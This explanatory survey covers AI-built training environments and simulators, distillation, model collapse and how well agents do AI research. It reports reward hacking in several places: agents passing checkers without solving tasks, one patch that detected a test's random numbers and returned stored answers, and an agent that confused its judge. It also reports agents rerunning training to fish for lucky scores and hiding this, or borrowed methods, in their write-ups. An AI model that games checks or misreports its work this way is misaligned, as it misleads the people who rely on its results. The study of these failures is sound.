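*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2024) extended the method to real robots. GPT-4 was told to include safety in the reward and to set up domain randomisation, which varies friction, mass and other physical quantities during training so that the policy cannot depend on one exact value. The policy may fail on a slightly different floor if the ranges are too narrow, and may learn to use excessive force or learn nothing useful if they are too wide. DrEureka therefore takes a policy trained with the new reward, changes one quantity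 at a time and records the range over which the policy still works. GPT-4 then chooses which quantities to vary and how far. It picked the lower half of the range for bounciness because the task did not involve bouncing, and a narrow range for gravity to represent slight slopes.

The test was a 5-metre walk at a target speed of 2 m/s on a real four-legged robot. DrEureka's 16 policies covered 4.64 m on average at 1.66 m/s, compared with 4.17 m at 1.32 m/s for a human-designed configuration. The plain Eureka policy covered 0 m. With DrEureka's safer reward but no randomisation, the robot also covered 4.17 m, so the reward seems to account for most of the improvement over plain Eureka. GPT-4's general knowledge of physics was of little use here without simulator measurements to narrow its choices. When it chose the randomisation ranges without the results of the one-at-a-time test, 15 of the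 16 policies moved dangerously and the average distance fell to 0.31 m.

In both systems, people still built the environment. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) has a language model invent the task and write the code for the environment too. It is a step towards the AI-generating algorithms that its co-author Jeff Clune had proposed. The code has four main functions. For the task of crossing a bridge with moving segments, "reset" puts the robot at the start of the bridge, "step" moves the robot and the segments, "reward" scores the robot's progress, and "terminated" ends the attempt if the robot falls. If the code does not run, the model gets the error message and up to five chances to fix it. A language model also rejects tasks that are too similar to earlier ones.

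The system uses an archive of tasks that its robots have learned or failed to decide how difficult new tasks should be. After robots had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, it combined the two. After a robot failed an obstacle course, it wrote one with fewer obstacles. In one run, the robots learned 16 tasks and failed 6. The model also wrote the test that decided whether a robot had succeeded, and the results matched human judgments only 72.7% of the time. This is a serious weakness because a wrong result affects which tasks come next. People supplied the physics engine, which limited what the system could build. More recent systems include SimWorld Studio, which *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) describes as an evolving coding agent that generates simulated worlds for robots and similar systems.

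### Environments by the thousand

In 2025 and 2026, much of the effort moved to environments for language-model agents, such as software projects, websites and office tools. Software tasks are relatively easy to produce in bulk because public code already contains problems with known solutions. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) describes a pipeline that collects past bug fixes from GitHub. An agent works out how to install and test each project, and the pipeline runs the tests before and after the fix to confirm that the results differ. The pipeline produced more than 32,000 tasks in 20 programming languages. *daVinci-Env* (2026) built 45,320 validated environments in about two weeks on 64 machines. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) instead inserts bugs into working code and keeps those that make a previously passing test fail. A language model then writes a bug report like one a user might send.

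Websites and office tools rarely come with ready-made problems and solutions, so agents have to generate everything. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, began with 100 names of popular websites and had GPT-5 produce 1,000 environments in the following order:

1. It describes a scenario, such as an online shop, and lists ten tasks that users might want done.
2. It designs a database that can hold everything those tasks require and fills it with sample records. The database is the state.
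3. It writes the tools through which an agent can read and change the records. These provide the permitted actions and the rules of change.
4. It writes a checker for each task that compares the database before and after an attempt. GPT-5 then reads this comparison and the agent's actions, and decides the reward.

Whenever a stage produces code, the pipeline runs it and returns any errors for correction. An environment with ten tasks cost about 57 cents, a tiny fraction of what people charge. Training on 526 of the environments raised the score of a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from 53.8 to 65.9 on an outside test of tool use, though the model gained only about one point on the hardest part. Variety mattered, since a smaller model got worse after training on only 10 environments but improved with 100 and then 526.

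Model developers now use similar pipelines. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an agent that built 1,827 environments. The agent made each task harder in steps, updating the solution and the checker each time. By September 2026 DeepSeek had added inspections, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). One agent builds the environment, tests it and removes traces that could give away the solution. Several others attempt the task. An inspecting agent then reads their attempts and looks for factual errors, mismatches between the task and its scoring, and ways to cheat. If it finds a problem, a repair agent makes changes and the task goes through the checks again.

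The checker is the hardest part to generate. A model that writes the task first must then work out the correct outcome, or leave that decision to people or to another model with its own biases. *AutoGym* (2026) therefore establishes a valid solution before it generates the task. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) pairs each task with a program that completes the task to prove it is possible, then uses the result to judge later attempts. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) describes a simpler rule, which discards a faulty environment after three failed retries.

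### Broken and exploitable tasks

These checks matter because many generated environments look right but do not work. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 websites generated by a language model and found an average of 12.4 defects in each. Some links led nowhere, and some pages gave different values for the same product. Missing buttons or steps were less common but most harmful, because they made a task impossible. An agent could complete only 48.6% of the original tasks, compared with 94.8% after automated checking and repair.

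Checking that the code runs is therefore not enough. In a sample of 100 Agent World Model environments, one language model reviewer found bugs in 74% and another in 83%. Most of the bugs were minor, and the reviewers judged that bugs blocked between 11.5% and 14% of tasks. An agent given a blocked task gets a low score however well it works.

Faults are common even when people wrote the tests. SWE-Gym is a widely used collection of training tasks from real GitHub projects, where the programmers' own tests decide the reward. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used two language models to compare each condition in the tests with the bug report that the agent sees. When a model flagged a fault, it had to write a different reasonable fix and show that the tests rejected it. By this standard, 55% of 2,001 tasks had tests that would reject some correct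 fixes, for example because a test called an internal function not mentioned in the report. The tests also accepted wrong fixes, which made up 26.1% of the 1,854 distinct patches that passed on the audited tasks.

GRPO's formula shows how the first kind of fault affects training. Suppose a model writes eight correct fixes, but only two happen to use the internal name that the test requires. The mean reward is 0.25, so those two fixes get an advantage of about +1.7 and the other six get about −0.6. Training then pushes the model away from six correct fixes. If none of the eight had used the name, all the advantages would have been zero, and the task would have done little harm beyond wasting computing power.

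Discarding tasks that a model never solves, as developers often do, mainly removes tasks that contribute almost nothing to learning and leaves the harmful ones in place. In the audit, 74% of never-solved tasks rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of tasks that the model sometimes solved. However, the faulty tasks among those it sometimes solved supplied a fifth of the groups from which it learned. Models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two held-out benchmarks than models trained on the same number of unaudited tasks of matched difficulty. Discarding never-solved tasks brought no such gain. Adding tests made no detectable difference either, but the tests caught only about a quarter of the wrong patches.

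An agent can also deliberately look for weaknesses in a checker. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) told three leading models to pass tasks without solving them, and did not show them the checkers. The models managed this on 409 of 1,860 tasks that agents complete in a command-line terminal, or 22%. The success rate depends on which model is attacking. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found that 22.4% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the correct fix when an older Claude model wrote the patches. With a newer Claude model the figure was 57.8%, so tests that are adequate for training one model may be too weak for the next.

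Some of these wrong answers have already become training data. Rajan tested 873 examples that developers had used to train an open coding model, and language-model reviewers judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes that had passed their tests. One of these fixes detected the test's random numbers and returned answers from a prepared table. The figure was 5.4% in a second training set. No person checked the reviewers' judgments, and a second reviewing model marked more of the examples as wrong.

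Reward hacking can also appear without any instruction to cheat. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned, while training with an automated checker, to put increasingly complex code into its answers. This confused the language model judging the answers, which then passed some that it should have failed. The researchers stopped this by adding a check on style. Such repairs need testing too, since Rajan found that 61.9% of the new tests a language model wrote to block wrong patches also rejected the correct fix. Training with flawed checkers may also teach a model to seek reward more generally.

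### When the simulator differs from the world

An agent that rewrites an existing simulator to make it faster can compare its version with the original. *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (2026) describes agents that rewrote a simulator of a running robot for $3.26 and the game Pong for five cents. The checks ran 100 episodes in both versions and tested whether a policy trained in one also worked in the other. A new simulator of the real world has no original program to compare with, so its author has to check it against measurements.

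Suppose that an agent writes a simulator for a small delivery vehicle and sets the friction between tyres and floor, μ, at 0.9. The true value on this floor is 0.6. Full braking slows the vehicle at a rate of μg, where g is 9.81 m/s², so from a speed v it stops in a distance of

d = v² / (2μg).

At 3 m/s, the stopping distance is 9 / (2 × 0.9 × 9.81), or about 0.51 m, in the simulator and about 0.76 m on the real floor. A policy that earns more reward for faster deliveries might learn to brake 0.55 m from an obstacle, with a 4 cm margin in the simulator. The vehicle never crashes there, but on the real floor it hits the obstacle at about 1.6 m/s.

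A few braking tests on the real floor, with no obstacles in the way, would catch the mistake. The real stopping distance is 1.5 times the simulated one at every speed, so even a gentle test at 1 m/s would show the vehicle needing 8.5 cm instead of the predicted 5.7 cm. Developers could then solve the formula for μ, correct the simulator and train the policy again. They could also randomise friction between, say, 0.5 and 0.9. A policy that could not sense the friction would have to start braking about 0.92 m from an obstacle to be safe across that range. More tests in the original simulator would not help, because they would all use the same wrong value for friction.

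An omission is harder to catch. Suppose the simulator now has the correct friction but contains no people, while on the real floor people sometimes walk into the vehicle's path. Every number in the simulator is right, and braking tests in an empty hall match its predictions. Randomising the friction does not help, because the simulator's state does not include people and no rule moves one in front of the vehicle. If someone steps out 0.6 m ahead, a vehicle travelling at 3 m/s cannot stop in time, even if it brakes at once. It would have to slow to about 2.7 m/s beforehand, but nothing in the simulator rewards slowing down near a doorway. Real data would reveal the problem only if it came from a place where people walk, and whoever planned the tests may have overlooked people for the same reason the simulator's author did.

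Some omissions from a simulator are harmless. DrEureka's simulator could not model how a soft yoga ball deforms, yet a robot that had learned to balance on a simulated ball stayed on a real one for an average of 15.4 seconds, with a loose strap for safety. Training under many physical conditions had probably made the policy robust to the difference.

Omissions also occur in environments for language-model agents. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes a calendar environment in which agents succeeded roughly 90% of the time when tasks gave the exact identifier of each calendar, and roughly 40% when tasks described the calendars in ordinary language. A set of tasks that always supplied the identifier would leave out much of the difficulty. Agent World Model's generated environments had no tasks in which the right response was to refuse,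 and its reward for correctly formatted tool calls penalised refusals. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model's overall score on the outside test rose, but its score on the part that covers such cases fell from 76.4 to 70.8. The smaller and larger models' scores on that part barely changed. The drop could be seen only because the outside test, which other people had built, included such cases.

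## How an agent's knowledge of the world enters the systems it builds

A language model has absorbed much of what people have written, and some of that knowledge ends up in the systems it helps to build. When an agent writes a simulator, it encodes the knowledge as explicit rules and numbers, such as a value for friction. The agent also passes on knowledge through the experiments it chooses to run, the training data it writes and the grades it gives other models' outputs.

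### Choosing experiments

Agents can propose far more experiments than anyone can run, so it matters how well they can predict the results. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, using records of 2,653 real AI experiments that had taken about 172,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. They gave Claude Opus 5 a description of a research setup and a proposed change, and asked it to predict the effect. They scored its predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the changes in the right order and around 0 if it guesses at random. Using only its prior knowledge, the model averaged 0.51 across five setups.

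One experiment tested a variant of Muon, a method for updating a network's weights, on Nanochat, a model that already used Muon. A simple statistical predictor forecast an improvement based on similar past experiments, most of which had gone well. Claude had no past results to consult, but it predicted that the change would make Nanochat worse by 0.035 bits per byte, close to the measured 0.036.

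Real results helped more than a better model. When Claude could also read earlier results from the same setup, its average correlation rose to 0.77. Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models in one setup, and the weakest with past results (0.64) beat the strongest without them (0.62).

An agent that can better predict which programs will work spends less computing time running poor ones. In *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote 15 candidate programs at each step, a language model compared them in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner. This raised the average score on 20 research tasks from 0.684 to 0.711. The score reached 0.729 when the model could run small pilot experiments before choosing. An idealised agent that ran every candidate, with no computing time charged, scored 0.748. Prior knowledge therefore closed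 about 40% of the gap between the original agent and the idealised one, and adding pilot experiments brought that to about 70%. The same model wrote and ranked the programs, so the gain did not come from a stronger judge.

Prior knowledge also limits what an agent tries. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes about 100 experiments that one agent ran on an unusual image classifier. The agent's first idea was to add a feedforward layer, a standard part of most modern language models, which supplied 21.4 of the 26.9 percentage points it eventually gained on the first benchmark. After it gained access to research papers, the share of its experiments that changed the code and not just the settings rose from 5% to 76%, although its instructions changed at the same time. It mostly adapted published ideas and kept returning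 to a small set of well-known papers. It could still depart from what it had read when its results contradicted it. Image models usually benefit from several attention heads (parallel units that combine information from different parts of the input), but the agent twice found that one head worked better here and kept it. This was a single run, so another agent might behave differently.

### Writing examples and copying probabilities

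The most direct way to pass on knowledge is to train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In distillation, the student learns to copy the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible answer. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, introduced the term and the standard method. For a language model, the possible answers are tokens. If the teacher gives token i the raw score vᵢ, its probability is

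pᵢ = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T),

where T is a setting called the temperature. The student's probability qᵢ comes from its own scores in the same way, and training lowers the loss

L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the next token can only be "Canberra" or "Sydney". At T = 1, the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the student gives each 0.5. With natural logarithms, the loss is −0.8 log 0.5 − 0.2 log 0.5, or about 0.69. The slope of the loss with respect to each of the student's scores is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T, which is −0.3 for "Canberra" and +0.3 for "Sydney". Training therefore raises the first score and lowers the second until the student also gives 0.8 and 0.2, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.50. If the student overshot to 0.99 and 0.01, the loss would rise to 0.93, so the student learns to match the teacher's uncertainty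 as well as its top answer.

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. At T = 2, the teacher's 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.67 and 0.33. This gives more weight to unlikely answers, which can carry a lot of knowledge. Hinton and colleagues trained a large teacher network to recognise handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller student network made 146 errors when it trained on the correct labels alone, but 74 when it also learned to match the teacher's probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, after the researchers corrected one value that made it answer "3" too rarely. It had learned about 3s from the teacher's probabilities, which showed which 2s and 8s looked a little like a 3.

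Developers often have only the teacher's text, not its probabilities. The student then trains on one sampled answer at a time, and the answer would be "Canberra" in about 80 of every 100 examples. It can still learn the same thing, but it needs more examples. However, text gives an agent more control over what the student learns. The agent can write thousands of examples of a rare programming error or an unusual kind of request, then discard those that fail a check.

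### Grading outputs

A model can also pass on knowledge by judging answers instead of supplying them. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes an early method for training a harmless assistant from a short list of written principles, with no human labels identifying harmful outputs. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles. It then compares pairs of answers, and its choices provide the reward for reinforcement learning.

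The principles contain very little of the knowledge needed to apply them. A principle might be only that the assistant should not give dangerous advice. Applying it to a question about cleaning products requires knowing that bleach and ammonia make a toxic gas. The grader learned this in pre-training, and the student can learn from its grades to act on it, even though nobody wrote it into the principles. Language models that write reward functions use their general knowledge in a similar way.

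Later methods use a model's judgement to decide what becomes training data. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a model checks its own solutions in three stages. It tries to infer the question from the answer and compares its guess with the original, looks for factual and logical errors, and judges whether the answer is complete. The pipeline can repeat each check several times and keeps only solutions that pass every time. Repetition catches the judge's occasional mistakes but does little against a false belief, because a model that is confident of something untrue will tend to approve it every time.

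### The information limit

A student that learns only from a teacher's outputs cannot gain information about the world that the teacher lacked. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, base this limit on the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let X be the facts about the task, Zₜ the teacher, D the data it produces and Zₜ₊₁ the student. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. If everything the student learns comes through D, then

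I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ).

Someone who knows about an accident only from one witness cannot know more about it than the witness did. Retelling or summarising the account cannot recover details the witness missed, and may lose others. Sampling more answers does not help either, because random variation carries no information about which answers are true. But many student models have also learned from other data, and they can use it to correct or surpass a teacher.

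An outside signal S, such as the result of an experiment, raises the limit:

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ).

The last term is the information the signal adds about the task beyond what the teacher already knew, so tests are most useful where the teacher is unsure. Suppose a teacher has written two programs, exactly one of which is correct, and thinks each is equally likely to be correct. A perfectly reliable test adds one bit of information. If the teacher is already 90% sure which program is correct, and its confidence is well calibrated, the test adds 0.47 bits on average. If the teacher is certain and correct, the test adds nothing.

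Experiments, code execution and proof checkers can all provide such signals. An experiment on a real floor measures friction, which reasoning alone could not determine. A proof checker, by contrast, only applies fixed rules, so its verdict already follows from the axioms and the proof. A learner with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that standard information theory therefore misses much of what real learners gain from computation. They point to AlphaZero, which became superhuman at board games from little more than the rules and a learning algorithm. The best strategies were implicit in the rules, but finding them took an enormous amount of play. A model can likewise learn things from running code or checking a proof that it could not have worked out in practice.

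A model can also improve without new information, by using what it already has more reliably. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then trained it on those solutions without checking whether they worked. Its success rate on a separate programming benchmark rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Adjusting the original model's sampling temperature got it no higher than 43.5%. Their explanation is that some points in a program allow only one correct token, while others allow several good approaches. The sampling cut off the least likely tokens, and training on the resulting solutions made the model more precise where only one token was correct, without making it settle on one approach where several were good.

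### Training on model-written data again and again

This gain came from one round of training. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that repeating the process can do serious damage. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and continued for several generations. The models got worse at predicting the original articles. By the fifth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with text about something translated into more than 100 languages. Performance fell only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data.

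They called this degeneration model collapse. Rare content disappears first, mostly because each dataset is a finite sample. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a particular disease, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 1,000 documents. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, a model that learns only from those documents cannot learn about the disease. Networks that cannot represent the data exactly, and learning algorithms that fit it imperfectly, add further errors in each generation.

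Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that these experiments largely replaced old data with new, whereas data on the internet accumulates. They trained series of small language models on short stories. Error rose from one generation to the next when each model's output replaced the previous dataset, but stayed level or fell when they added that output to the original stories and all earlier output. In image models, accumulation slowed the rise in error but did not stop it, and generated faces lost details such as glasses.

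They also analysed a simple linear model, in which each policy's effect is easy to calculate. The table gives the error after n rounds as a multiple of the error after the first round.

| Training data in each round | Error after n rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Latest model's output, fixed amount | n | 100 |
| Latest model's output, amount growing each round | 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n | 5.2 |
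| Original data plus all models' output | 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n² | 1.6 |

Growing the dataset slows the damage, but the error can still grow without limit. Keeping the original data holds the error below about 1.65, no matter how many rounds follow.

Later work disputes how reassuring this is. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can still do worse than one trained on real data alone. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), some researchers think accumulation only delays collapse and that each round may need fresh real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. The disagreement is partly about terms, since *Position* (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in the literature, some of which conflict. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean error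 that keeps growing, while the 0.1% result concerns progress that stops, so both can be true. Keeping real data prevents the worst outcome but does not make model-written data as good as real data.

For code, filtering a model's output could in principle replace real data, but no filter tested in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) kept the models from getting worse. All four small code models scored lower after five rounds of retraining on their own output. One Qwen model fell from 37.2% on a standard programming test to 4.3% with no filter, 9.8% when the researchers kept only code that compiled, and 12.2% when the model chose its own best work. With the compile check, 89.8% of the training programs ran, up from 33.4%, but a program can run and still give the wrong answer.

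The self-grading filter did best on that test but was worse than no filter on another. In the clearest case, the grades rose while the code got worse. Self-grading can fail because filtering multiplies the probability of each program by its chance of acceptance. If a model comes to approve everything it is likely to write at the same rate, those chances cancel out and the filter does nothing. When Li and colleagues retrained a judge on its own verdicts, it instead became stricter each round until it rejected nearly everything, although the answers it was judging had not changed.

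A more accurate check can make repeated training work. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) describes a code model trained only on programs that passed a strict execution test. Its gains built up from round to round, and it beat the original trained model on all 25 held-out tasks. Eight attempts per task with the strict test gave better results than 32 with a looser one. Developers may therefore get more for their money by making the check more accurate than by generating more data.

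### Gaps and false beliefs

All of these methods pass on a teacher's mistakes as readily as its knowledge. If the teacher in the distillation example gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.8, the same loss would teach the student to say "Sydney". A grader with the same error would reward that answer, and an agent with it would have no reason to test it. Gaps in the teacher's knowledge, like omissions from a simulator, are harder to notice. The agent that Safdar and Saadeldin followed never proposed several of the directions in its instructions, including distillation from a larger model, so no one could tell from its experiment log whether any of them would have worked.

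If one model picks the experiments, writes the data and grades the results, it has the same blind spots at every stage, so agreement between the stages is weak evidence that they are right. A second model helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes, and models trained on much the same text probably make many of the same ones. Freezing the grader or its written principles prevents drift but also preserves any errors in them.

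Developers can reduce the problem by using evidence that does not depend on the teacher. Hinton and colleagues found that distillation worked better when the student also trained on correct labels, and *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (2024) notes that such labels make the teacher's errors less likely to reach the student. Keeping the original human data protects rare knowledge. Keeping records of failed experiments, as Wang and colleagues recommend, gives the next agent better evidence than what it has read. These measures work best where answers are easy to check, as they are for much code and mathematics. They offer less protection where only another model is available to judge the answers, or where a student picks up traits that nobody can see in the data.

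## How well agents do AI research

Agents do AI research much better when people have specified more of the work in advance. They do best when given a fixed goal, starting code and scoring metric, and worst when they have to find a new method or decide what evidence would settle a question.

Early tests specified nearly everything about the task in advance. RE-Bench, from the non-profit evaluator METR, compared agents with human experts on seven machine-learning engineering problems under time limits. In OpenAI's PaperBench, agents had to reproduce published papers. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), they had to reproduce 19 known improvements to the training code of a small language model, sometimes with hints. These tests are now mostly of historical interest, though METR included RE-Bench in the larger set of tasks it used for its first time-horizon estimates.

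### Tasks with checkable answers

To estimate a time horizon, METR first works out how long each task takes a human expert, usually by averaging the times of people who completed it. Agents then attempt the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a logistic curve for each agent, which predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. In a simple form, the curve is

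P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ),

where t is the human time, h is the agent's time horizon and β controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%. Suppose h is 27 hours and β is 1. The agent would then succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person 6.75 hours and on 90% of tasks that take 3 hours. So although 27 hours is more than three working days for a person, someone who needed a 90% success rate could give this agent only tasks of about three hours or less.

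*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that public models have reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. It estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat skilled people who tried the same tasks.

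Such figures are getting harder to estimate. If an agent solves nearly all the tasks, the data no longer show the task length at which its success rate drops to half. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. In the same month, METR (2026) found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated attempts it had flagged. R&D World reported that discarding those attempts removed the data for several long tasks and gave a horizon of 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of its figures for that model robust. Longer tasks would help, but timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of expert work.

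Choices in the analysis also matter more as fewer tasks remain unsolved. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model early in the year, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend deserves more trust than any one horizon. However, the reanalysis could not rule out a bias in the trend that would arise if the people METR timed on harder tasks were more skilled.

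Another problem is that the time a task takes humans does not translate evenly into difficulty for an AI system. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that it does. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so this should mostly affect comparisons with older models.

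METR's new set also includes tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and rated models a year earlier "clearly below" it. Apparently, an evaluation can meet that bar without being useful to the people who asked for it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish.

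### Training a small model in fewer steps

Agents can also be given a task with a clear score and left to choose their own methods. In August 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect published *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which describes 153 runs by 18 models. The task was based on the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. The agents had to train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed level of error on unseen text in as few steps (updates of the model's weights) as they could. Each agent had eight H200 chips, no internet access and, in the longest runs, more than a week.

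The starting recipe needed 3,290 steps. To claim an improvement, an agent had to train its recipe eight times from fixed random seeds that it could not alter. The average error had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand tries. Prime Intellect measured success against the human record of 2,600 steps, which was still an open claim in the contest. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, so it closed

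(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 / 690,

or about 82%, of the gap. The table gives the best run for some of the models.

| Model | Steps needed after 24 hours of agent time | Steps needed at the end | Length of run (days) | Share of human gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52.2% |
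| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8.1% |

Some of Fable 5's lead comes from running for longer. After 24 hours it was only 35 steps ahead of Opus 5, less than the roughly 54 steps that typically separated two runs of the same model with the same harness at that point. Prime Intellect also started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising, so these results come from good attempts. The gap between the strongest and weakest models is still far too large to be noise.

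The models mostly had the same ideas but tested them differently. Weaker models dropped a whole family of methods after one bad run, or decided an idea did not work after their own bug caused a crash. Grok 4.5 lost a useful technique twice this way. Stronger models repeated experiments that had borderline results and returned to failed ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Opus 5 set a new record by retuning a setting it had already explored. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began to test pairs of changes that hurt results alone but improved them together.

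Many agents also questioned what people had told them. The instructions overstated how much results vary by chance, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured the variation itself. In 42 runs, the agent went on to find that the same recipe with the same seed gives slightly different results each time, because the chips do not repeat their calculations exactly. That variation is much smaller than the difference between seeds, so an agent that knew about it could compare two recipes on one seed and detect smaller improvements with the same amount of compute.

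However, no run produced a fundamentally new method. The successful changes all resembled published ones, some of which the models may have read about in training. Prime Intellect had suspected that agents in its earlier experiments were relying too much on other people's entries, but removing internet access made them only slightly more creative. It could not tell whether the lack of novelty came from a real limit in the agents or from the contest, which rewards many small adjustments to a well-studied recipe.

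How well agents compare with people also depends on the date of the comparison. In May, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported about 10,000 trials by two agents, in which Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, beating the human best of 2,990. Three months later, the human record was 2,600. In a similar test by Intology, another company, agents with about 2.7 days and no internet access recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. The 82% therefore applies to one strong model on a long run, and other agents in other versions of the contest have done much worse.

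### Inventing a method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which is scored numerically, required agents to develop a new post-training technique (a way to improve a model after pre-training) that beat a strong existing baseline. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compared the agents' gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each could use 3,000 chip-hours of computing and had no internet access.

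Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared the methods after similar training time and counted only the parts that the task allowed. Sol also seems to have got that gain by copying methods it had already learned. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

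The agents' write-ups made their work look better than it was. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the agents' methods in detail without making clear that these did little or came from earlier work. Someone who relied on these reports would have to check every result, which would use up some of the time the agents saved.

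Newer models had probably seen SDPO in their training data, so the evaluation could no longer test whether they would have invented it, only whether they could make it work. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly reimplementing SDPO, without saying so in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several experiments went badly. Epoch AI also gave the original Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so a shortage of ideas cannot be the agents' only problem. However, the evaluation uses only one target method, and another might have been easier to find or reproduce.

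### Answering an open question

Many research projects have no score to improve. Researchers must decide which hypotheses to consider, which data would test them and when the evidence is good enough. Peer review is one way to judge such work, but it is unreliable. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many machine-written papers and report only the ones that were accepted.

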